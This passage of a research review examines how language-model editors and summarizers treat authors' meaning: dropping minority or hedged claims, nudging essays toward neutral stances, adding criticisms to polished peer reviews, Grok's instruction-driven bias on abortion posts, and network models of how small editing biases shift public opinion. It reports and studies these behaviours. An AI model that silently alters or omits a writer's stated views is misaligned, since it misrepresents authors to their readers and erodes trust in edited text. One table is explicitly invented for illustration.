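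The study defined a minority in two ways. The first was people who said their opinion differed from that of most people in the US. Their answers scored up to 0.08 lower than the rest on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on AI. The second was answers with unusual content, which the researchers identified using embeddings. These scored 0.03 lower on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. Across all ten questions, with 300 answers each, the average gap was 0.036 for unusual answers and 0.001 for randomly chosen ones.

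A gap of 0.036 is small on a scale of 0 to 1, but the best and worst of the 18 models differed by only 0.07 in their overall scores. The scoring model's ratings correlated moderately with those of human raters, at about 0.48. The direction of the result, which was the same for every model in the ten-question test, is more reliable than its exact size.

The two groups overlapped by less than 10%. Many people who felt they were in a minority had written fairly ordinary answers, often in hesitant language. One person was unsure whether tariffs would help or harm and wanted more data. The researchers suggest that models overlook hesitant answers more easily, though they didn't test this by rewording the same opinion with more confidence. When shortening a text, a model might cut an author's hedge or, if the researchers are right, drop the claim because she hedged it.

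The people with unusual answers often didn't think of themselves as unusual. One said that tariffs help restart conversations about race, and another used AI to brew kombucha. On tariffs, the researchers looked for unusual answers separately among supporters, opponents and people in between, so they mostly found rare reasons, not just rare conclusions. The study is therefore some of the best available evidence on how models treat odd reasons like the memo's point about rambling callers, even though it concerns crowds.

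Position didn't explain the gaps. The researchers tested two models for order effects and found no consistent pattern, even with 1,000 answers. The paper's introduction still lists order bias as a finding, and *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) repeats the claim, but the detailed results don't support it.

Models also give few personal reasons when they write comments themselves. *DOCKET* (2026) compared human and model-written comments on proposed US regulations and found that only 0.8% of the models' claims drew on experience. About 60% were about procedure, compared with 16% of people's claims. This suggests what a model may treat as a normal public comment, but it doesn't show that a model would delete a user's experience, because a model writing from scratch has none of its own to report.

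### What may carry over to one author's text

No published experiment on shortening or other kinds of editing appears to have compared how often models drop dissenting and conventional claims from a single author's draft. Any difference has to be inferred from the likely causes of the losses in summaries.

The pressure to drop claims certainly carries over, since any text shortened far enough must lose some. In *ARC*, Elaraby and Litman (2025) provide the closest evidence on single documents. They had eight small open models summarize 1,049 legal opinions and 40 scientific articles. For each essential argument, they calculated the share of its facts that the summary stated correctly, then averaged these shares. A summary that kept all of one argument, half of a second and none of a third would score 0.5.

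On the legal opinions, the best model scored about 0.73 and the human-written summaries 0.98. On the scientific articles, the best models scored about 0.8, close to the human summaries. One likely reason for the difference is that arguments made up only about 8% of the text in the legal opinions, while about three-quarters of the sentences in the scientific articles contained one. A model might similarly miss the key sentence when someone writes two pages about a dispute with her landlord and states what she wants in a single line. However, Elaraby and Litman didn't compare popular claims with unpopular ones, and stronger models might do better.

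Position probably matters less in a short draft. The debates averaged about 25 speeches and the legal opinions more than 4,000 words, so both had long middle sections that a model could underrepresent, unlike a 100-word memo. A dissent on page six of a ten-page report is probably at greater risk, although the results for GPT-5 and for the public comments suggest that the effect depends on the model and the task.

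A preference for frequent content could carry over in a less obvious way. *Summaries as Centroids for Interpretable and Scalable Text Clustering* (2025) gives a simple example of how it works in a crowd. Two people ask about booking train tickets and a third wants to cancel one and get a refund. The summary mentions only booking. A single author has no crowd to outvote her, but she may spend most of her text on the view she opposes. Consider this invented letter:

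> Everyone on our street wants speed bumps. They point to the school, the blind corner and last year's crash. The council has even offered to pay. I think bumps would just send the traffic past the nursery on Mill Lane.

Three of the letter's four sentences describe the other side. A model that kept the most prominent theme might write, "Residents want speed bumps because of the school, the blind corner and a recent crash." That summary is faithful to what the letter says about the other side, but it omits the writer's objection. Shortening may be especially likely to remove dissenting views, because dissenters often have to explain what everyone else thinks before they disagree.

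Other causes may not apply when an assistant shortens one person's writing. A model that summarizes many reviews has to reconcile conflicting opinions, and *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can create a consensus that doesn't exist. One author's memo normally has one position, so there are no conflicting opinions to reconcile. The paper also reports that some strong models, including GPT-5, could represent disagreement reasonably well even when summarizing conflicting film reviews.

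Asking a model to shorten a letter rather than summarize it may also help preserve the author's position, because a shortened letter stays in the first person while a summary describes the text from outside. But the model could also keep the "I" and weaken what follows it. Nobody seems to have measured which happens.

An experiment could separate these causes by adding more versions to the paired drafts proposed earlier for editing. Researchers could put the dissenting sentence at the beginning, middle or end, and state it once or three times. Models could then cut each version to three-quarters, half and a quarter of its length. Authors should also shorten the drafts, because some of them would drop the sentence too.

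### Is it fair to leave out a rare view?

One can reasonably defend the models in these studies, since a summary has to drop something. A fair summary might give each view space in proportion to the number of people who hold it. If three people out of 300 hold a view, their share of a 200-word summary is two words. Even one short sentence would overrepresent them, and might lead a policymaker to think the view was common.

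This defence also limits what the study of public comments can prove. Its comparison with random answers shows that unusual content received less coverage. But a perfectly proportional summary would also produce a gap, because common themes fit most answers and unusual answers don't share them. Showing that the models were unfair would require comparing the space each view received with its share of support.

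*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* argues that models should represent minority views faithfully even when they combine opinions toward a majority position. If one commenter notices that a proposed bus route crosses a weak bridge, the council needs to know, even if nobody else mentions it. An assistant can write "one resident warned that the bridge is weak," which fairly represents both the warning and how many people raised it.

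The argument from proportion mostly fails for a text by a single author. The memo about the repairs phone line presents its author's own conclusions, not a survey of the housing association. Her colleagues' disagreement gives her a reason to write it and doesn't justify an editor shrinking her objection.

Cutting each part in proportion to its word count works no better. "I'm against closing the repairs phone line" takes up seven of the memo's 100 words. In a 40-word version it would get about three, which isn't enough to say what she opposes. The story of the man who smelled gas is much longer, but it is there to support her conclusion. A claim's importance depends on its role in the argument, and authors often state their main point briefly.

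An assistant also has reason to protect a dissenting claim more than its length suggests, because readers fill gaps with what they expect. Many colleagues will assume that a loyal employee supports a plan, so cutting her opposition from a memo would leave them believing the opposite of what she thinks, while cutting her support would not. As a rough measure from information theory, a claim that readers would have guessed with probability p carries −log₂(p) bits of information. That is about 0.15 bits for a claim they would have guessed 90% of the time and about 3.3 bits for one they would have guessed 10% of the time. Surprising claims aren't always important, but when two claims matter equally to an author, cutting the more expected one misleads readers less.

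The defence is partly right, because a tight limit can force an author to give up a rare reason, and sometimes she should. If the memo's author had room for only one argument, she might choose the one her colleagues would accept most readily, even though she prefers the point about rambling callers. That choice depends on what will persuade her colleagues, and she knows them better than the assistant does.

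Proportion also matters when an author reports what other people think. Suppose a head teacher writes up 40 parents' comments on school uniform and then recommends keeping it. An assistant that shortens her report can reasonably give more space to a complaint from 25 parents than to one from a single parent, but it should keep the numbers so that readers can tell the two apart. It should also keep her recommendation at full strength, even if all 40 parents disagree, because the recommendation is her own view.

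## What writers and readers report about edited text

Some researchers have asked writers and readers what they think of such changes. Writers were often content with text that did not match their own style, and expert readers tended to find passages clearer after a model had edited them. But most of the readers could not know what the author had meant, and many of the writers were working on text a model had drafted. Their approval is therefore weak evidence that an edit kept the author's meaning.

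### A trial with 100 essay writers

Abdulhai and colleagues paid 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 to write without a language model and 55 to write with GPT-4o mini in a chat window, which the participants could use however they liked.

The researchers counted 28 of those 55 people as light users of the model and the other 27 as heavy users. The light users were those who said the model had generated less than 40% of their text and whose chat transcripts were consistent with this. Twelve of them refused to have the model generate any of the essay.

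Heavy users rated their essays as less creative than the control group did, and much less in their own voice. The researchers report a test statistic, t, for each difference. For groups of n₁ and n₂ people, it implies an effect size of about

d = t × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

The differences in creativity (t = 2.11) and voice (t = 5.80) are about 0.5 and 1.4 standard deviations. But heavy users were about as satisfied with their essays as the control group, and said they had struggled about as much. The groups were so small that the trial had a good chance of detecting only differences of roughly 0.7 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a moderate drop in satisfaction.

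Light users gave ratings much like the control group's, but some still adopted the model's wording. One of them asked for comments on a draft that mentioned laughing at a great joke with family and said that "money is not needed for happiness". The final essay left out the joke, used the model's phrase "witnessing breathtaking moments" and said that money "is not strictly necessary".

The researchers also used GPT-4o instead of human raters to label each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the control group. This is a relative increase, so if 40% of the control essays were neutral, for example, about 68% of the heavy users' essays would be.

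Some essays are hard to label. One person who wrote without a model argued that money can bring happiness, but only when it meets real needs such as food or medical care. A judge could reasonably call that supportive or neutral. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the model-generated essays failed to convey people's actual opinions. But the questionnaire before the trial asked about writing habits and attitudes to AI, not about money and happiness, so some of the neutral essays may have been accurate.

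The trial's main limitation is that access to the model was assigned at random, but participants with access chose how heavily to use it. Heavy users may therefore have differed from the control group from the start. Abdulhai and colleagues cite a 2025 National Literacy Trust survey in which young people who struggled with writing were more likely to adopt AI text wholesale.

The difference in neutral essays could arise in the same way. Suppose 40% of each group had no firm view about money, and everyone wrote what they thought. If 18 of the 22 undecided people with access became heavy users, two-thirds of the heavy users' essays would be neutral, 67% above the control group's share, even though the model changed nobody's mind. Comparing all 55 people with access to all 45 without it would avoid the problem, since 40% of the essays in both groups would be neutral. Selection is a less likely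 explanation for the ratings of voice, because someone who lets a model write half her essay has an obvious reason to say it doesn't sound like her.

### Editing a model's draft to sound like oneself

An author who approves a model's edit has to tell whether it still sounds like her. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, where the model wrote first and the person edited. Their 81 participants chose kinds of writing in which personal style matters, such as wedding vows, eulogies and apologies. They wrote two texts alone. For the others, they listed the details they wanted to include, received a draft of about 150 words from OpenAI's o4-mini, and edited it to sound like themselves.

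The researchers measured style with an embedding model that places texts by the same author close together. To test the model, they gave it an unaided text and had it search 81 candidates for another by the same author. It ranked the right text first 45% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing, so the measure captures a good deal of personal style but not all of it.

Editing moved the drafts toward the writers' own style (an effect size of 0.55) and away from the model's (0.41). But the edited drafts were still much closer to the model's style than to the writers' unaided texts (1.43). They also resembled other people's edited drafts more than the writers' own unaided work. The writers nonetheless rated the edited drafts as just as representative of their style as the texts they had written alone (a difference of 0.01 standard deviations).

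Baumler and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. Writers may have removed well-known signs of AI text, such as dashes, and overlooked less obvious ones. Or they may have noticed the remaining features and not considered them part of their style. The edits show that participants cared about small differences in wording. One changed "cozy" to "comfortable", and another cut a line about a man "whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man". Participants also reported correcting facts in about 31% of the drafts, although the model had worked from their notes.

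The measurements may understate how well people did. Each person's unaided and edited texts were for different tasks, and someone may write an apology differently from wedding vows. The details were also invented, so nobody was going to use the vows at a real wedding. On the other hand, the researchers excluded anyone who never edited a draft, which probably removed some of the people who cared least about style. They also didn't ask recipients, and a fiancé who has read someone's messages for years might notice what the writer missed.

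When asked how they would prefer to write such texts in future, 58 participants chose editing a model's draft, 20 chose writing alone and three chose using the draft unedited. Participants found writing alone somewhat more demanding and time-consuming. Those who preferred writing alone gave more weight than the others did to the drafts' lack of originality, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much style mattered to their choice.

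### Expert readers and clearer prose

Clarity also helps preserve a writer's meaning, because readers miss claims they can't follow. If a tenant's complaint is so confusing that her landlord misses the request for a new boiler, a clearer version conveys more of what she meant than her own words did.

Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, tested whether experts find text easier to read after a language model has improved it. They took passages from 2022 papers on language technology and had GPT-3.5 Turbo improve them, using prompts that colleagues and students said they used for their own writing. Twenty researchers in the field then compared 200 originals with the model's versions, with two people rating each pair. On a scale from 0 (no preference) to 2, they preferred the model's version by 0.44 for clarity, 0.25 for excitement and 0.12 for authenticity.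 They also rated it 0.08 higher for trustworthiness, but that difference was not statistically significant.

These averages are modest, and for many pairs the raters preferred the original or had no clear preference. The model was also several generations old by 2026. Still, the benefit doesn't seem to depend on readers favouring AI. Five raters gave interviews afterwards and were generally negative about AI writing, though they weren't sure which passages a model had edited.

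Raters judged how the passages read, not whether they still made the same claims. Miletić and Falk note that models often removed references when improving a text. A sentence such as "Earlier systems fail on long documents" reads more smoothly without two citations in the middle, but a reader can no longer check who found this. A rater could find the new passage clearer and have no reason to object.

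Formulas that estimate readability from features such as word length give the opposite result. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) found that since 2022, abstracts of scientific papers released before peer review have used longer words and scored worse on such formulas. This doesn't contradict the experts. A specialist has no trouble with "utilize" or "subsequently" and may benefit more from better-organized sentences, while a patient reading about her own illness might find the long words harder. The trend also includes many abstracts that no model edited.

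Readable text may also receive less scrutiny from the people responsible for it. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), Hazra, Lee and colleagues had people with relevant expertise revise abstracts for a hypothetical conference, and rewarded them for abstracts that expert reviewers accepted. Some abstracts came from published papers, and a model generated the others from the same research. The editors changed both kinds about equally when they knew the source, but when they didn't, they made fewer changes to the AI-generated abstracts, often because they found them more readable. The source made no difference to the reviewers' decisions.

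### Weak and strong abstracts

Editing may help weak drafts more than strong ones. In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Queiroz Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026) analysed 869 of these editing sessions, then had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 edit the same 90 abstracts. They scored every version on five qualities, using features a program can count, such as passive sentences or the distance between a subject and its verb.

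The human editors barely changed the average scores. The models changed them more, especially when the prompt included a rubric describing the five qualities. The table shows the average percentile before and after the rubric-guided edits, for abstracts that started below or above the median on each quality.

| Quality | Below median | Above median |
|---|---|---|
| Agency (clear who does what) | 26 → 60 | 75 → 71 |
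| Economy (little clutter) | 24 → 42 | 74 → 79 |
| Structure (main parts of a sentence close together) | 26 → 45 | 76 → 73 |
| Coherence (sentences connect) | 25 → 36 | 74 → 60 |
| Framing (problem and main claim well placed) | 33 → 50 | 76 → 64 |

On average, the weaker abstracts rose from the 27th percentile to the 47th. The stronger ones improved slightly in economy but got worse in coherence and framing. Their small drops in agency and structure were not statistically significant.

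Part of this pattern may be regression to the mean. An abstract can score unusually low or high on a quality partly by chance, and almost any rewrite will tend to bring it closer to the average. This could explain the whole result on coherence, where the gains and losses were similar in size and the overall average did not change. It can't easily explain the result on agency, where the weaker abstracts gained 34 points and the stronger ones lost only four. The human editors also tended to lower the scores of the passages that started out best, so the problem isn't unique to models.

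The models' rubric listed what the program would count, which makes the gains less impressive. When given general instructions about good abstracts instead, the models significantly improved only economy and framing. No reader rated the model-edited abstracts, and the scores don't show whether the edits preserved the claims. The rubric also lists "empty hedges" among the clutter that makes a text less economical, so a model that applies it too strictly might remove a meaningful hedge.

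The models also changed more text than people did. Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues took 200 small edits that people had made and asked the models to improve the same text. With the general instructions, 86% of the models' edits affected a sentence or more, compared with 37% of the human ones. Telling the models to keep to the human editor's scope lowered their figure to 53%, but they then improved the weakest abstracts less.

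### What writers want to keep

Writers differ in which parts of the work they want to do themselves. In *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms*, Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 writers from a range of genres. Those who cared most about content, such as academics, wanted to keep control of planning and ideas, while those who cared most about form, such as creative writers, wanted to control the wording and revision. A biologist might therefore welcome a reworded paragraph that a novelist would resent, even if the edit kept every claim. With only 15 interviews, the study can't show how common these differences are.

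In *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), people used AI tools for emotional writing, such as gratitude letters and reflections, and 8% raised concerns about authenticity or voice. One said that "AI tends to erase personality and authenticity from writing" and declined to use the tool for something meaningful. Another wanted a button to open the assistant only when she needed it. More people (15%) asked for better and less repetitive suggestions. These percentages count only the people who brought a subject up, so they probably understate how many care about it.

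Reza and colleagues cite earlier research in which writers were more willing to accept AI support in areas where they lacked expertise. Those areas can be narrow. A nurse who is unsure about commas may know how many beds her ward needs, and asking for help with the commas doesn't mean she wants that number changed. People who ask for the most help with language may also find it hardest to spot a subtle change in meaning, though none of these studies tested this.

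A sense of ownership is different from a sense of voice. The story writers in *TombWriter* (2026) claimed AI-assisted text as their own but said it lacked their voice. *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026) studied 176 people, who wrote an email alone and then a proposal and a cover letter with AI suggestions, in varying order. On a 7-point scale, they felt about 1.0 point less ownership of the proposal and 0.85 less of the cover letter than of the email, and the effort they reported fell by about 0.9. The drop in ownership may partly reflect the kind of document, since people might feel closer to an email than to a proposal even without AI.

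Half of these participants received model suggestions matched to a sample of their earlier writing. Their sense of ownership was about 0.43 points higher than that of the others, even though they used more of the suggested text.

### What a satisfied author may mean

An author who says she is happy with an edit may endorse the changes, may have missed them, or may have noticed them and left them because fixing them would take effort. Only endorsement meets the earlier standard of keeping what an author approves after seeing the change. A developer who trains a model on users' approval would reward the edits in all three cases.

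The studies suggest that each of these happens, but can't establish how often. The heavy users in the essay trial knew that their essays didn't sound like them, so failing to notice this can't explain their satisfaction. They may not have cared about their voice in an essay written on an assigned question for a fixed $8. They could still have missed a shift toward neutrality. They were afterwards asked an open question about how well the essay reflected their views, but writers who hadn't noticed the shift couldn't have reported it. Failing to notice is a more plausible explanation for the people who edited wedding vows, because they believed they had restored their own style. Effort probably plays a part too, since participants in two of the studies found writing with AI less demanding than writing alone.

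An experiment could separate the three by varying what participants see and how hard it is to undo a change. Each participant would bring a draft they planned to send, such as a complaint or a job application, list its main claims, and say how sure they were of each. A model would then edit the drafts, and the researchers would randomly assign participants to three groups. The results below are invented.

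| What the author sees | How she restores her wording | Changes kept, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A clean new text | Retyping it | 90 |
| The new text with changes highlighted | Retyping it | 70 |
| The new text with changes highlighted | One click | 40 |

When the changes were highlighted, authors kept 20 fewer, so they had kept about that many because they hadn't noticed them. When changes were also easy to undo, authors kept another 30 fewer, which they had been keeping to save effort. They endorsed the remaining 40, at least on that day. If an author would have missed a change and also wouldn't have bothered to undo it by retyping, this method counts it under effort.

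The researchers should report claims, hedges and voice separately, because an author may notice a missing joke at once but overlook a missing "probably". They would also need to check whether highlighting makes authors reject changes regardless of merit, for example by including harmless corrections, such as spelling fixes, and seeing how many authors undo those too.

An author's approval of an edit can also change. After reading a fluent edit, she might believe she had been surer than she was, and the list she made beforehand would show this. Asking her again a week later, with both versions in front of her, would show whether she still preferred the edited one.

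## Deployed systems and effects across many writers

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the drafts and the prompts. Evidence from everyday use shows what people do with language models, but it usually doesn't include the author's draft, so nobody can check what an edit changed. Everyday use also raises the question of what happens when the same model edits the posts or reports of many people who read each other, which can't be answered by asking one author whether they are satisfied.

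### Peer reviews at a machine learning conference

Researchers review and score papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a scientific conference that publishes its reviews. In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) ran a commercial AI-text detector, made by Emi's company Pangram, on the roughly 75,000 reviews for the 2026 conference. The detector classed 15,899 of them as fully AI-generated.

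Abdulhai and colleagues used these labels to select about 9,000 papers that each had one review classed as entirely human and one classed as entirely generated. Comparing reviews of the same paper keeps its quality from distorting the result, since a strong paper should raise both scores. The generated reviews averaged 4.43 and the human ones 4.13. The abstract describes the difference as a full point, but these averages are 0.3 apart. Most of the available scores were two points apart, so the same gap would appear if about one generated review in seven had a score one step higher.

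GPT-4o then picked up to three strengths and three weaknesses from each review, using a fixed list. The table shows some of the published figures converted to approximate shares of reviews.

| Point made in the review | Human | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity as a strength | 17% | 12% |
| Clarity as a weakness | 14% | 6% |
| Writing and presentation as a weakness | 12% | 4% |
| Relevance as a strength | 10% | 7% |
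| Novelty as a strength | 17% | 16% |
| Generalization as a weakness | 11% | 18% |
| Scalability as a weakness | 3% | 7% |
| Reproducibility as a strength | 2% | 4% |

Generated reviews were less than half as likely as human reviews to complain that a paper was unclear. If that pattern spread, authors would have less reason to write clearly. But the differences in criteria may depend on the models and prompts. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), three models reviewed 300 papers from the same conference. They criticized missing comparisons with other methods more often than people did, and criticized high computing requirements less often. Abdulhai and colleagues found roughly the reverse on both points.

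The pairing also can't control for differences between reviewers. Someone who has a model write a review may be busier or less expert than the other reviewer, and might have given a higher score even without the model.

### Why generated reviews say little about light editing

The comparison depends on the detector's labels. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested Pangram on reviews from 2017 or earlier and on versions that models had polished or expanded. Pangram labelled none of the original human reviews as AI. When models were told to polish reviews while preserving the content, it labelled 3.1% of the results as AI. Even if reviewers had used models to polish four-fifths of all the ICLR reviews in this way, that error would account for only about 2.5 of the 21 percentage points.

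Pangram labels more reviews as AI when the model has more freedom. It labelled around 20% as AI when the polishing prompt allowed the model to add content, for example by leaving out the instruction to preserve the original content. The figure was over 90% when a model expanded a human reviewer's main points, typically from about 160 words to 680. The "generated" ICLR reviews therefore probably include some in which a person judged the paper and a model wrote most of the sentences. Emi reports that reviewers could use AI for spelling and grammar, although Abdulhai and colleagues describe it as prohibited for writing these reviews. ICLR required reviewers to disclose any use.

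Emi found that review scores rose with the amount of AI involvement, and argues that reviewers were letting AI judge the papers, because rewording an opinion shouldn't change the score. The same trend could appear if reviewers who used more AI already tended to give higher scores. But models do tend to score papers higher than people do. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), a GPT model gave ICLR papers scores well above the human average.

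If Emi is right, the higher scores are weak evidence about editing. Reviewers enter scores separately from the text, so polishing a review doesn't change its score. A fully generated review may have had no human draft whose meaning could be lost. The study is better evidence of what happens when people delegate the whole task.

Saha and colleagues provide more direct evidence on editing. They found that models asked to polish a review sometimes added new content. This happened more often when the prompt included the paper under review, omitted an instruction to preserve the technical content, or set a word limit longer than the draft. Models tended to treat the limit as a target. A reviewer who wrote 200 words and set a limit of 400 might therefore submit a criticism she had never thought of, and the paper's authors would have to answer it.

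A randomized experiment at another large conference, ICML 2026, found that allowing reviewers to use language models had almost no effect on scores. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, assigned reviewers either to a ban on language models or to a policy that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. Average scores were 3.31 under the ban and 3.32 under the permissive policy, and acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer. In a survey afterwards, polishing was the most common use reviewers reported.

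Many reviewers broke the rules, which would have hidden part of any effect. Among surveyed reviewers, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported a use it did not allow. Pangram classed 52% of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 37% under the permissive policy. Even if the extra 15% of reviews with AI involvement had caused the whole difference in scores, the effect on each would have been less than 0.1 points. Polishing is therefore unlikely to change scores much, but the experiment did not test whether polished reviews kept the reviewers' criticisms.

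### Features on X and LinkedIn

The social network X has an "Explain this post" feature that uses the Grok model to give background on a post. Tsirtsis and colleagues audited it by running Grok with the instructions X has published for the feature. They ran it five times on each of 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion. Each answer contained three short claims, and a model judge classified all 1,170 claims by the side they supported.

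For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half of the claims supported the post's position and 4% opposed it. The researchers estimated the gap in support at 24 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from 9 to 38.

The researchers traced most of this gap to one of the four guidelines in Grok's instructions: "provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". ("Based" is internet slang for being unapologetically oneself.) Including this guideline increased the gap by about 20 points. Without it, they found no statistically significant bias. All the posts were from 2016 and about one topic, so the guideline might have a different effect on other subjects.

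This Grok feature comments on posts without editing them, so readers can still compare the author's words with Grok's claims. The audit therefore can't show whether Grok would change an author's stance in an edit. But an editing tool also follows developer instructions that the author may never see. In the post-improvement experiment, instructions about political views shifted Gemma's edits.

Researchers can't establish how a product will behave by testing its underlying model with their own prompts. To audit the writing tool in an email program, a word processor or a phone, they would need to run known drafts through the product itself. They would also need to repeat the test regularly, because the company can change the model or its instructions without telling users.

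LinkedIn offered an AI tool for editing posts for more than two years. According to Engadget's *LinkedIn is testing a 'seems like AI slop' reporting tool*, the company once promoted its "rewrite with AI" button on every post. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button* that in July 2026 LinkedIn replaced its "enhance your post" tool with a proofreader meant to leave the user's voice unchanged. In effect, the tool's task changed from improving a post in any way to making minimal edits.

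LinkedIn made the change as part of a campaign against low-quality AI content. TechRadar's *LinkedIn is finally set to crack down on AI slop* quotes the company as saying that people may use AI to write, but posts "need to represent your voice and your perspectives". Tsirtsis and colleagues tested models on a similar task but not LinkedIn's tool, so their results don't measure how often the tool changed what people meant.

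### How a small bias can grow in a network

If many people use the same editor, they also read each other's edited posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues studied this with an extension of the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard mathematical model of how people influence each other's opinions. An opinion is again a number from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Before anyone else sees an opinion x, the editor changes it to

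f(x) = mx + (1 − m)v,

where v is the opinion the editor treats as neutral, and m is how much of the author's own opinion survives. If m is 1, the editor changes nothing.

People then form their next opinion from two things: the opinion they started with and the edited opinions they read. If λ is the weight they give their starting opinion, then

new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average edited opinion they read.

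In a simple case, everyone starts at 0.5 and gives that starting opinion a weight of 0.2. The editor has m = 0.9 and v = 0.7, so it pulls every post slightly towards "in favour".

1. The first edit changes 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.52.
2. After reading each other's posts, people hold the opinion 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.52 = 0.516.
3. They write new posts from 0.516, which the editor changes to 0.534. After reading those, they hold an opinion of about 0.528.
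4. Opinions stop moving when the new opinion equals the old one, so x = 0.1 + 0.8 × (0.9x + 0.07), or x = 0.156 + 0.72x. Solving this gives x = 0.156 / 0.28, or about 0.557.

One edit moves a post by 0.02, but people's opinions eventually move by 0.057, nearly three times as far. The first round moves opinions by 0.016, and each later round adds 72% as much as the one before, so the total is 0.016 / (1 − 0.72). Most of the shift happens within ten rounds. By then the posts look even more favourable than their authors are, because the editor turns an opinion of 0.557 into a post of about 0.571.

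Tsirtsis and colleagues prove a general version for networks in which everyone is equally attached to their starting opinion and the total influence each person has on others is the same. People can start with different opinions. The eventual shift in the average is the average bias of one edit multiplied by

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)).

In the example the multiplier is 0.8 / 0.28, or about 2.86. If people gave their starting opinion a weight of 0.6 instead, it would be 0.4 / 0.64, or about 0.63, and opinions would move less than a single edited post does. The network amplifies the bias only when people are fairly open to influence.

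The average can also hide a loss of dissent. Suppose two equal camps start at 0.2 and 0.8 and read only posts from their own side. If the weights are the same but the editor treats 0.5 as neutral, the same calculation puts the camps at about 0.29 and 0.71. Without the editor, they would stay where they started. The overall average is still 0.5, but both camps have become less sure of their views without reading any arguments from the other side.

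### Simulations and their assumptions

Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated the process on real social networks, including a Twitter network of about 81,000 users and 1.8 million follower links. They replaced the simple editing formula with curves fitted to Gemma 3 12B's actual edits and let only some users edit their posts with AI.

In one simulation about abortion, 40% of users initially leaned in favour. Without AI editing, the average opinion stayed against, but it moved towards support as more users adopted the editor. Across topics, a stronger bias in the edits generally went with a larger shift in opinion. With 60% of users editing their posts, the shift on abortion was up to 8.9 times the average bias of a single round of edits, the largest ratio among the settings tested. The ratio can also be large because a single round of edits has little bias, even if opinion changes only slightly.

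The shift was greatest when the two sides were almost equal in size and the editor favoured the slightly smaller one. In another version of the simulation, people with strong opinions were less likely to use AI, but the average still moved in the direction of the editor's bias.

These results depend on several assumptions: users who adopt the editor apply it to every post and accept what it produces; readers take the edited post as the author's real opinion, even if it sounds machine-written; and nobody learns anything from the news or from talking to friends offline. If authors corrected the edits or readers discounted them, the effect would be smaller.

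The simulations also use one model, so every edit on a topic follows the same pattern. If half the users in the worked case had an editor with a neutral point of 0.7 and the other half had one with 0.3, the two biases would cancel and the average would stay at 0.5. But the biases of competing products may not cancel, since the researchers found similar biases in models from different companies.

Researchers have tested the original Friedkin–Johnsen model against human experiments and real data, but Tsirtsis and colleagues have not tested their extension on people using an editor. They recommend a large study on an online platform. For now, the extended model gives a reason to take small biases seriously, but it can't predict how far public opinion will move.

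### Whether an author can waive a loss to public debate

An author can usually give up her own wording or even a claim, because the text is hers. But if edits change what thousands of readers believe other people think, her consent may not be enough, because she can't consent on those readers' behalf. Suppose 200 residents write to a council about a bus route, and each asks an assistant to improve the letter. If the assistant makes every letter slightly milder, each resident might be content with the result, but the council would wrongly conclude that the town has no strong objection.

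This argument gives developers a strong reason to preserve stance by default. Neither a single user nor an assistant editing one letter can detect that a tool softens most people's objections. But developers can measure the average bias over many edits and correct it, even if it is too small to matter in any one of them.

The effect on public debate is a much weaker reason to refuse an author who wants a change. Suppose a resident decides that her letter to the council is too angry and asks for a gentler version. The new letter would show the council how she has chosen to present her view. An assistant that kept her anger for the good of public debate would be making her speak for a cause she hadn't chosen. Her letter would also make almost no difference to the debate as a whole.

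Informed choices may also add up to a loss. If every job applicant asks for standard English, regional phrases may disappear from applications, and employers may become even less used to them. But it would be fairer for employers to change how they judge applications than for an assistant to refuse an applicant's request.

Concern for public debate can also justify opposite policies. One developer might preserve angry objections because democracy needs dissent, while another might soften them because democracy needs civility. If either goal could override what authors want, the developer would be deciding how public debate should sound. A safer principle is that readers have an interest in knowing what people chose to say, whether moderate or extreme. This supports faithful editing without favouring any opinion.

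An institution can legitimately set stricter rules when it needs people's independent judgment. A conference can forbid reviewers from asking a model for criticisms, even if every reviewer would be happy to ask, because the conference and the paper's authors rely on the reviews. The reviewer knows the rule when she accepts the task, but she wouldn't know if an assistant secretly decided that her opinion was too valuable to change.

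Tsirtsis and colleagues think the law currently offers little help. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess risks to elections and civic discourse, but the researchers doubt that courts would count a slight bias in edited posts as such a risk. They also think the EU's AI Act is unlikely to cover it. Developers would therefore mostly have to measure and correct the bias voluntarily.

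The collective argument matters most when an author hasn't made a choice. Many people click "improve" without thinking about how firm their conclusion should be, or tell the assistant to do whatever it thinks best. If two edits would serve such an author equally well, the interests of other readers favor the one that keeps her stance and her unusual reason for it. If she then asks for something milder, the assistant should write it.

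## How preservation can be measured

Nobody can read millions of edits, so researchers detect losses like these with automatic measures that compare a draft with its edited version. Each measure misses some kinds of damage, and none can show what the author wanted to keep.
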